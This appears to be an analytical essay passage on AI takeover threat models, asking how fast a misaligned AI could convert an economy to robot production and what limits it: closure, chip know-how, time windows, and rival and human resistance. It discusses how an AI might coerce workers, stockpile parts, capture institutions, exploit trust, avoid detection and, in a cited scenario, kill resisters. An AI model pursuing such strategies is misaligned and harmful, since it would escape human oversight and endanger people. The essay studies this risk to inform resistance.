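Output would have to double every three to four months to grow from 5 or 10 million robots a year after three years to a billion a year after five. Robots that built robots might manage that, but ordinary factories almost certainly could not. Until such robots exist, the parts count is the better guide, because it is based on things a robot contains.

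The economy's composition therefore matters at a finer level than whole industries. A country with a huge car industry has plenty of assembly halls but may have few makers of precision reducers. An AI in the housing economy might lack both, although the lack of reducers would probably delay it more. The kind of robot also matters. Drone makers supplying the war in Ukraine started in workshops rather than purpose-built factories and passed two million small drones a year. Denain and Rivière think that 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable by the end of 2030. An unsuitable economy would hinder an AI less if it needed drones more than robots with hands.

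### People directed by AI

Until there are enough robots, an AI could use human labour. In their Forethought essay, Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, automated factories build robots and more factories without human labour. In the third, machines on the scale of cells or molecules build almost anything.

They estimate a tenfold rise in output during the first stage by multiplying three gains. AI instruction might double what each worker produces, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning might triple what each firm produces, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Office workers moving to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which they round to ten.

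Some of these gains overlap, since the best firms presumably hire the best workers and own better machines. Ten times the output also requires about ten times the steel and electricity. Shulman says his own similar estimate ignores the time needed to build tools for the additional workers. The tenfold estimate is therefore closer to what people could produce once properly equipped than to what they could produce in the first year. Still, new machine tools explained only a small part of the growth in American metalworking during the war, so labour and organisation can achieve a lot with old equipment.

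This stage gives the scale view its strongest support. People may be the most adaptable productive asset in any economy, as the Californian aerospace workers suggest. A nurse can learn to wire a motor from an AI speaking through a headset, but a clinic can't produce steel. The housing economy has as many workers as the machinery economy but fewer tools for them to use, so it would start more slowly, though the gap would be much smaller than a comparison of factories alone implies.

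This works only for an AI whose instructions people follow. An AI that people trusted could act as an ordinary manager and pay ordinary wages. An AI that people recognised as hostile would have to coerce workers or do without them, and coerced workers would have many ways to sabotage the robots they built. The composition of the economy would matter more in that case, because the AI would have to rely on whatever machines it could already control.

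For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which adds about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of buildings and equipment. It could therefore in principle reproduce its own capital in two years, and better management by AI might shorten that to one year or less. The second starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Accounting for the rapid construction of new factories lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human mental work brings it back to about one. The first method treats food and medicines as if they were machines. The second, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less, has the same weakness as Shulman's payback calculation.

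They expect the pace to increase because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Evidence from other industries suggests that the growth rate might double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. Nine doublings would then take five and a quarter years instead of nine. As growth sped up, an early lead in robots would amount to less and less time.

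The third stage would make the composition of today's economy almost irrelevant. Davidson and Hadshar note that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. If an AI could design machines that reproduced that fast from common materials, it might need only a well-equipped laboratory, not a machine-tool industry. Nobody knows whether such machines are possible, or how long even a very capable AI would take to invent them.

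### Whether general-purpose tools can make everything

The second stage assumes that factories can make whatever factories need. A production system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. A system with full closure needs only raw materials and energy from outside.

The idea became important in a 1980 NASA summer study of whether a factory on the Moon could copy itself, the results of which were published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The study began with John von Neumann, whose growth model described an economy reproducing itself. He had also imagined a single machine that could reproduce itself. It floats in a "sea" of spare parts, picks them up one at a time, keeps those its instructions call for and joins them together. When the copy is complete, it copies the instructions too. This shows that self-reproduction involves no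 logical contradiction, but the machine gets complicated parts ready-made, and in a real economy somebody has to make them.

NASA's team therefore designed a factory that would start from lunar soil. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 100-ton "seed" whose robots would dig up the soil and melt some of it into paving. One part of the factory would extract chemical elements, another would turn them into parts, tools and electronics, and a third would assemble these into machines. The factory would grow outward in a circle until it reached its planned size. The team proposed finding whatever the design could not make, adding equipment to make it, and then checking what the new equipment itself required, which is the hard step. The later paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* defines full closure as making every component and also every tool needed to make those components.

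A small gap in closure can greatly limit growth. Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 90 per cent of its own mass. Each copy then needs ten tons of imported parts, so a supplier that ships ten tons a year permits only one new factory a year, however many factories already exist. At 99 per cent closure, the same shipment permits ten. Either way, the number of factories grows by a fixed amount each year, not by a fixed percentage, unless the shipments also grow. An AI could get around this for a while by stockpiling the missing parts before it broke with its human suppliers.

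A general-purpose machine tool can't close the gap by itself, because it can't make all of its own parts. Bradley (1980), in *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System*, recalls a member of NASA's advisory council asking why engineers were so timid, when "a lathe can produce a lathe, properly operated". Bradley answered that the work on such systems was still incomplete. The council member also left out most of what goes into a lathe. A lathe can cut its own spindle and screws, but it can't cast its iron bed, wind its motor or make the chips in its controller, and without the controller a person has to operate it.

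A workshop with a furnace, a milling machine, a grinder and a few other tools could make most of a lathe's mechanical parts. The chips are harder to make, because their features are thousands of times finer than a good machinist can cut. Making them takes purified silicon, special chemicals and machines that print circuits with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines. Shulman points out that each one contains thousands of parts, and that many of its suppliers make something that no one else sells and that has no other use. Those suppliers need unusual tools too. No general-purpose machine can make all of these tools and parts, so an AI would have to reproduce a whole set of specialised firms.

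Chips make up a negligible part of a factory's weight, so a system could have over 99 per cent closure by weight and still be unable to make a single controller. For the same reason, Binder's argument that chips are too small a share of total capital to hold back growth applies only while the chip industry is running and just has to expand, not when an AI has lost the industry and has to recreate it.

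Early experience with robots that make robots supports the same conclusion. Freitas and Zachary report that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open a plant in 1980 where robots would build robots, supervised by 100 people. Fanuc expected to quadruple output in five years with only 200 people. Freitas and Zachary thought that using robots to build robots would lower their price, that cheaper robots would find more uses, and that this cycle would repeat. More than four decades later, Denain and Rivière find that output of robotic arms doubles about every eight years. Growth has been this slow partly because the arms could do only a few jobs, which limited demand. But a plant like Fanuc's also buys materials such as steel and silicon chips from other firms, so automating its own work lowers only part of the cost of a robot.

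### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

Closure also separates an AI that can build robots from one that could outlive humanity. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In Cotra and Lee, Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee both base their estimates on judgement rather than calculation, so their reasons matter more than their numbers.

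Cotra expects companies to automate mental and physical work at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent in general. Lee reasons from machines he has reported on. Six years before the conversation, he watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus, and they worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but most places still have no delivery robots. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99 per cent of situations about ten years ago, and learning to handle the rest took years.

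Starship is weaker evidence than Waymo. Lee suspects that low profits held the delivery robots back, and an AI or a government that wanted robots to gain power would not need them to be profitable. Waymo had a rich parent company and strong reasons to hurry, so its slow progress is better evidence of how difficult the work is.

They disagree about hands for a similar reason. Lee argues that no robot hand has the touch sensors and fine control of a human one, and that picking up an object without crushing it is harder for a machine than dancing. Cotra thinks that poor control software is probably a bigger obstacle than poor hardware, as it was with driverless cars. If so, better AI would immediately make existing robots more useful. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions the argument that robots could make up for a weak sense of touch with other sensors, just as driverless cars use lasers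 because their cameras are worse than eyes. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs. This brings him somewhat closer to Cotra, because it implies that bad hands would make automating most tasks more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

He is on firmer ground with repairs. A human body can work for decades, but a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. The effect on growth is easy to calculate. Suppose that each robot does enough work to make p new robots a year, including its share of the factories and mines, and lasts L years. The robot population then grows at a rate of

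g = p − 1/L

If each robot builds one new robot a year (p = 1) and lasts three years, the number of robots grows at a rate of 0.67 a year and doubles in about a year. Robots that last one year only replace themselves, and robots that last six months die out. Human mechanics can extend the robots' lifespan (L) while the robots are still unreliable, but an AI without people would have to solve the reliability problem before its robot population could grow at all.

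Lee also thinks that the remaining human jobs would be too widely scattered for a small group to do. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor to connect a cable. Cotra had asked whether an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. If keeping AI running now takes 50 million people, which fits her guess of tens of millions, then automating 99 per cent of the work leaves half a million. Getting down to 5,000 means automating 99 per cent of the remaining work, and the last jobs are likely to be the most awkward and the farthest apart.

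Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would take over many such jobs at once. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because their developers trained them on a broad range of examples. She expects robots to learn many kinds of physical work together in the same way, once developers have enough examples of it. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines and to pay a person to do the last 1 per cent of the work, because that is cheaper than buying a robot that does everything. He would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong.

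The number of people a misaligned AI still needs may matter more than when it will need none. Lee agrees that AI could run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Cotra worries most about the point when the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then manage with a few coerced or willing helpers. She would like someone to map the entire AI supply chain, from mines to chip plants, and track how many people it could lose without stopping.

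### Knowledge inside chip plants

Lee doubts that anyone could quickly restart the chip industry without its staff, because they have tacit knowledge, meaning skills they have not written down. He gives the example of thousands of workers in Taiwan who each know that a particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a certain fault. He says most routine work in chip plants is probably already automated, so the remaining workers are there largely to deal with faults.

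Cotra expects it to be profitable to train AI on this work, because AI companies badly need more chips and chip plants are not expanding fast enough. Lee doubts that replacing the staff with AI would make a plant run much faster. Collier points out that a shortage of trained workers holds back new plants in the United States, so the profit would come from building more plants. Lee agrees that more plants would be very profitable but suspects that the real obstacle is the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese know-how.

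If he is right, companies would pay to remove that obstacle, because a record of what the experts do, made while they are still there to ask, would be worth billions to anyone who wanted to open a plant elsewhere. Human firms might thus solve the problem for a misaligned AI without meaning to. But recordings capture common faults much better than rare ones, and a fault that occurs once in ten years may never appear in the training data.

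For rare faults, an AI would have to resort to trial and error, as Cotra suggests. That is slow in a chip plant, because a wafer typically spends two or three months in production before anyone can test the finished chips. An AI could run many experiments at once and measure wafers along the way, but it would still have to wait for the finished chips to learn some things. Lee's estimate of decades assumes human learners. Cotra is probably right that a very capable AI would need less time, but neither gives a way to calculate how much less.

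Losing the experts' knowledge would not stop the AI at once, because its existing chips would keep working. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about half would be left after six or seven years. The AI would survive the loss of the experts if it could restart chip production within that time, but it would run short of computers if restarting took decades. It would not face this problem if it kept the experts at work.

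## How long a misaligned AI would need, and would have

A misaligned AI would benefit from chips that last six or seven years only if people left it alone for that long. Nobody has measured how much time such an AI would have, because none has yet tried to take over an economy. Forecasters have written scenarios instead, and the time the AI has in each depends mostly on the writer's assumptions.

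The scenarios are easier to compare if we treat the physical capacity that the AI's plan requires as a third quantity, separate from conversion time and the window for action. That capacity could be anything from the data centre that already runs the AI to a complete chip industry.

### Months or decades

The case for a short window rests on competition. *AI 2027* assumes that the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind it. Leading developers have also been replacing their best models every few months. If a rival or a successor would end the AI's chances, the AI would have less than a year, about as long as it takes to build one factory in a hurry. It could then use only the robots, weapons and computers that already existed. The machinery economy would probably have more of these, but its lathes would be of little use within six months.

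Replacing the AI with a newer model might not end its chances of gaining power, though. Developers who train the new model by the same methods may give it the same unwanted goals, and in *AI 2027* the misaligned system helps design its own replacement. If the goals carry over, the time available to pursue them extends beyond any one model.

A rival only months behind the leading AI might also be years behind it in research. By late 2027 in the scenario, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), the leading system makes a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week. At that pace, a rival three months behind would be 13 years of research behind. Factories would not speed up to match. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing, from obstacles to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes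 to build factories. If only research accelerated, the leading AI would have far better designs than its rivals but hardly any more machinery to build them with.

Nobody, including the AI, would know in advance how long the window would last. A simple way to allow for this is to assume a constant risk of correction or defeat, so the chance of lasting t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the average window. The table applies this formula to the conversion times imagined at the start, one year for the machinery economy and five for the housing economy.

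| Average window | Chance of finishing in the machinery economy | Chance of finishing in the housing economy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | Almost none |
| 2 years | 61% | 8% |
| 10 years | 90% | 61% |
| 50 years | 98% | 90% |

The mix of the economy matters most when the average window is about two and a half years, but it matters to some degree at any length. The risk to the AI would probably not be constant. It might be highest soon after release, when people are still testing the system, and fall as they come to rely on it. That would help an AI in the housing economy, because its extra four years of waiting would come after most of the risk had passed.

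A misaligned AI might have a long window because trust builds up. BMann Consulting's *AI 2027* reproduces part of the scenario's darker ending, in which people grow more confident with every week that passes without obvious treachery. An AI in that position could safely wait while people expanded the economy on its advice.

### Control before growth

An AI might also have plenty of time because people had already lost the ability to stop it. Kokotajlo, who was later lead author on *AI 2027*, made this argument in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He objected to colleagues who expected rapid growth in world output to give warning of dangerous AI. He argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and that this could come years before or after growth speeds up.

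He argues that both events would result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. Speeding up the world economy means automating a great many jobs, which requires AI that costs less than the workers, but an AI that guided a political faction might be worth running at a million dollars a day. New products also need designs, tests and factories, and their makers have to displace established firms, which could take several years. Politics and war are often quicker, as when Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.

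The AI might not have to conquer anyone. Kokotajlo argues that once its opponents have no influence, delay works in its favor. When he wrote in 2020, those opponents were "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who published blog posts, so it might have been enough for powerful people to keep believing their safety measures had worked. AI safety gets far more attention now, which weakens this part of the argument but doesn't refute it.

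One of his imagined cases combines early loss of control with slow growth. A government and a technology company pool their computers and build an AI of roughly human ability that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is poor at handling objects but good at predicting people, and it soon neutralises its opponents. The AI is far too expensive to transform the economy, and the restrictions that reassured the government also slow it down. World output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The housing economy would suit this AI nearly as well as the machinery economy, because the AI would have years to wait in either.

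Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although growth in world output did not pick up much until about 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his post, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that growth was already accelerating by 1700, when the world's population was growing by 0.18 per cent a year, up from 0.09 per cent earlier. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought that most of his points still held.

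The precedent also gives the composition view some support, because a small amount of the right capital mattered more than a large economy. Europe could control the world's oceans without most of the world's output, but it needed ocean-going ships and cannon, and other regions had few that could match them.

Another objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to seize power, so growth should accelerate somewhat before an AI could take control. Kokotajlo replies with a guess that if faster growth required automating 30 per cent of human tasks, an AI that could do that many might well be able to do at least one of the things that lead to a loss of control. Binder gives a reason to expect the abilities to arrive together. He argues that remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning, so an AI that could do every remote job could also operate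 machinery. If he is right, the gap between the loss of control and rapid growth is mainly the time it takes to build things.

Kokotajlo's argument is about total output, but most of it applies equally to the mix of goods and services produced. An AI that gained power through politics would acquire the existing army, electricity grid and ministries of whichever country it was in. Statistics on machine-tool production would be no better than GDP as a warning of that.

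*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which industry eventually matters. By 2030, the AI has captured political institutions so thoroughly that few people would resist. For about three months, it covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, building around the people who live there. When they get in its way, it kills nearly all of them. People lose control before the AI builds those factories, so the factories affect how long people live but not who is in charge.

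Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since revised their forecasts more than once. In late 2025 they moved the arrival of the most capable systems later, to around 2030 in Kokotajlo's case, and in early 2026 they moved it somewhat earlier again. These revisions change when the scenario begins. The time the AI then needs to build a robot economy is a separate assumption. A later start would also give people more years to build clinics or machinery first, so their choices would have a larger effect on what the AI found.

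### Taking control and living without people

An AI might therefore need little industry to gain control but an enormous amount to survive without people. If so, the economy's mix of industries would hardly affect whether the AI gained control, but it would affect how long the AI continued to need human workers.

In the housing economy, the AI would need people for longer, so it would have a reason to keep them alive, and they might be able to bargain with it. Kokotajlo says the point of no return would probably be a period in which people gradually lost influence, rather than a single day. That period would not be over if staff could still shut down the power stations and chip plants, so a slow conversion might postpone the point of no return.

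Workers can use this leverage only if they know there is something to resist and can act together. Similarly, the additional years in the housing economy help only if somebody uses them. In *AI 2027*, workers mostly trust the AI, so their importance to the economy doesn't help them.

The claim that taking control requires little industry also has exceptions. An AI that had to defeat an alert government by force would need robots and weapons before it won, and a self-sustaining economy afterwards. The machinery economy would help it at both stages. At the other extreme, Kokotajlo notes that some AIs might want to cause a catastrophe, or threaten one, without caring whether they survived it. He thought that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth. An AI with such aims would not need an economy, so restricting its access to machine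 tools would achieve little.

### Whether people could do the same

People and other AI systems can convert factories too, so the outcome of a contest depends on how much more one side gains than the other. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) is a useful starting point for this comparison. It supposes that whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that its holders can later use it for whatever they decide they want.

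If the assumption held, an AI that controlled a tenth of the world's resources would end up with roughly a tenth of the influence. When it converted its factories, people would convert theirs too. The economy's mix would slow both sides equally, so it would have little effect on the balance between them. The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* is somewhat like this. China's AI is misaligned but has less computing power and ability than its American counterpart, so it agrees to cooperate in return for some resources in deep space.

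Two groups can own capital of equal value but very different equipment. Suppose an AI controls 2 per cent of the world's capital, all of it in the fastest-growing mix, while everyone else has the other 98 per cent in today's American mix. By value, everyone else has 49 times as much capital as the AI. In Binder's model with plants running around the clock, having today's mix is about as bad as having a quarter as much capital in the fastest-growing mix, so the effective ratio is closer to 12 to 1. If the AI also started growing two years before anyone else and doubled its capital every year, the ratio would fall to about 3 to 1. With a four-year start, the AI would be ahead.

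In this example, the better mix of factories gives a substantial advantage, equal to a two-year head start. People could cancel much of it by starting their own conversion promptly. If they waited four years, the delay would set them back more than having the wrong factories.

In *A 2032 takeoff story*, the rivals' strengths differ even more. China is five times ahead of its rivals in energy, talent and robots but five times behind in capital and computing, so which side has more resources depends on what is scarce that year. China is also 15 years behind in the machines that print chips, and advances at twice ASML's historical pace. At that rate it would match ASML's starting position after seven and a half years, but would need 15 years to draw level if ASML kept moving at its old pace.

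Christiano meant the strategy-stealing assumption as a premise for other arguments and discussed many ways it could fail. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* groups some of them. AI may be easier to build for goals whose achievement is easy to check, and groups may cooperate more easily on simple goals. Some human values also require people to survive, so a misaligned AI could put pressure on those who hold these values by threatening people's lives. Jessica Taylor's argument for the assumption works only if one side's gain is always the other's loss. That condition fails when one side threatens to destroy things that both could have used.

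Having to provide for people would be only a small handicap in an industrial race against a misaligned AI, since consuming half of output barely slows growth in Binder's model. The handicap would be greater if the AI could attack the systems that keep people alive and didn't need such systems itself.

In the comments, Wei Dai, who writes about AI strategy, also objected that people may not understand a subtle plan well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the AI working for them would value resources using all the information available to the misaligned systems, so it would acquire machine tools if those were going to be decisive. This depends on people having a trustworthy AI of comparable ability, which they might not have. Even without one, they could probably understand why factories would be useful. Industrial conversion is one of the easier strategies to copy, as both sides showed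 in the 1940s.

Christiano was more worried that people would not try to imitate a misaligned AI's strategy. They might instead hand it their resources because doing so seemed like a good idea. If the AI were already managing both the robot industry and the government's response to it, nobody would be left to imitate its strategy.

### Leads that last and leads that grow

People might copy the AI's strategy but start later. If both then grow at the same rate, the AI stays ahead by the same ratio. For example, if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the AI four times as much output for as long as their growth rates stay equal.

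The same delay leaves a larger gap in output when growth is faster. At 3 per cent a year, a two-year lead means about 6 per cent more output. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth after* compares this to the Tour de France, where riders a fixed number of seconds apart spread out along the road as they speed up downhill.

A follower has to grow faster than the leader to catch up, and if it grows only slightly faster, catching up takes a long time. If the leader were four times as large and doubled every 12 months, a follower that doubled every 10 months would need ten years to catch up. By then the leader would have grown about a thousandfold, assuming neither side had run out of land or energy.

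Growth could also accelerate, and then a lead in size would widen by itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the pace. The larger an economy is, the faster it grows. If one economy starts twice as large as another, it is four times as large by the time it has tripled, and ten times as large by the time it has grown ninefold. A poor mix that held an economy back at the start could therefore leave it permanently behind, which would be a much stronger form of the composition view than anything in the turnpike models. The formula is only an illustration, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth greatly.

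Countries that trade grow somewhat like a single economy, so if the other countries traded among themselves, a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them, not just a quarter. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Cutting off trade would still hurt a leader that had to reinvent ASML's machines, for example. But if an abrupt break cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share, and at high growth rates it would recover quickly.

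Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover. No single country has most of the world's factories and workers either, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, for example, German manufacturers. The AI would show German workers how to build robots in German plants, and the next generation of robots would therefore be built in Germany too.

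This is reassuring about the dominance of one country, but less so about a misaligned AI. If the same AI gave the instructions in every country, its influence would spread with the technology. Germany, for example, might own as many robots as the United States but have no more control over them than the United States had over its own.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubts that other countries could keep up by copying, because people leak and steal secrets at a human pace while an AI might advance much faster. The commenter thinks that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Whether a blockade would work depends on how much manufacturing and raw material the country needed to start its robot economy, so the composition of growth matters here too.

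Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models when a lead fades and when it feeds on itself. In the simplest version, x is the leader's advantage in technology and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both in logarithms. They change according to

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z·z

Negative values of λ make leads fade, as rivals copy the technology and the leader runs out of new uses for it. The terms β and ρ counteract this, since using AI improves it and better AI has more uses. When both λs are negative, the lead grows if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. For example, if each advantage fades at a rate of 0.2 a year, the gaps shrink by 10 per cent a year when β and ρ are both 0.1, and widen by 10 per cent a year when both are 0.3.

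Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in about a fifth, conditions favoured convergence. Those shares reflect the chosen ranges and are not probabilities. The hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to open, and in 96 per cent of the cases where it did, AI was speeding up its own improvement. Slow investment delayed the widening gap but could not prevent it if the technology was already pulling the leader ahead.

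That result fits the view that the difficulty of building capital has more effect on when an economy changes than on whether it does. But the model has only one good, so it doesn't separate kinds of production, such as medical care and machining. It also leaves out loss of control, since the leader in the model is a country whose AI follows instructions.

A misaligned AI might begin with the resources of a single company. Forethought considers a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To equal the rest of the world's capital of about $400 trillion in that time, the company would have to double its own every month. At one doubling a year, catching up would take 8.6 years. Forethought doubts that capital would double monthly immediately after AI reaches human level, though it later added that a burst of software progress beforehand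 would make this more plausible.

The comparison overstates how much wealth the company would need if the aim is power rather than a majority of the world's wealth, because houses would not need to be counted. If only a tenth of the $400 trillion could help to make more capital goods, the company would need to pass $40 trillion, which would take 5.3 years at one doubling a year. The useful share might be even smaller in a world that had put its growth into housing. Such a world would have less useful capital for a misaligned AI to take over, but also less with which to counter an AI that built its own factories.

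A lead on Earth might end when the leader runs out of room to grow and others catch up. Forethought suggests that a leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A misaligned AI could therefore make a temporary lead permanent if it kept the lead long enough to claim those resources.

### Who would notice, and who would have to agree

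A misaligned AI that needed a new industrial base would have trouble building it in secret. Steelworks, mines and power lines are visible from the air, and if machinery output doubled within months, the increase would appear in trade figures and prices.

Seeing robot factories would not reveal what they were for. In a New York Times column that The Star republished, Kokotajlo told the journalist Kevin Roose that if people kept AI under control, he could imagine most lives in 2030 staying largely the same, with hyper-efficient robot factories filling special economic zones nearby. The factories in *AI 2027*'s worst ending would look much the same from outside. An observer would need to know who controlled the robots, and the buildings provide little evidence of that.

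Conversion also needs the consent of owners, who have to sell or refit their plants, of workers, who have to turn up, and of governments, which have to approve sites and power connections. Any of them can delay it, as American car makers did in 1941 when they agreed to cut car production by only a fifth. An AI that people trusted could usually get their agreement, as the one in *AI 2027* does, and governments afraid of a foreign rival might suspend their rules.

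An AI acting without people's consent would need robots to replace those who refused to work for it, and some means of force to hold the sites. It would need both before it had built the industry to make them. A hostile AI might manage this if millions of capable robots were already at work in the economy.

Resistance works better when it starts early. Sytsma simulates a follower that waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware. At medium strength, these restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the cases in which AI was not accelerating its own improvement, but in only 6 per cent of those in which it was. The simulations concern rival economies. A government facing a misaligned AI inside its own borders could also stop construction directly, if it still controlled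 its police and was not relying on the AI for advice.

Rivals abroad could also intervene. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers what China might do if it expected the United States to reach superintelligence three months before China did. It might attack American data centres, or the danger might lead both countries to make a deal. Either would give a misaligned AI less time, although an attack could also make people hand more authority to their own AI systems.

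An economy's mix of industries affects how conspicuous all this would be. In the housing economy, suddenly turning to robot plants would break sharply with normal business, and many owners, builders and planners would have to agree to something unfamiliar. In the machinery economy, another robot plant would be routine. Suppliers, permits and a trained workforce would already be in place, and nobody would have a particular reason to ask what the plant was for.
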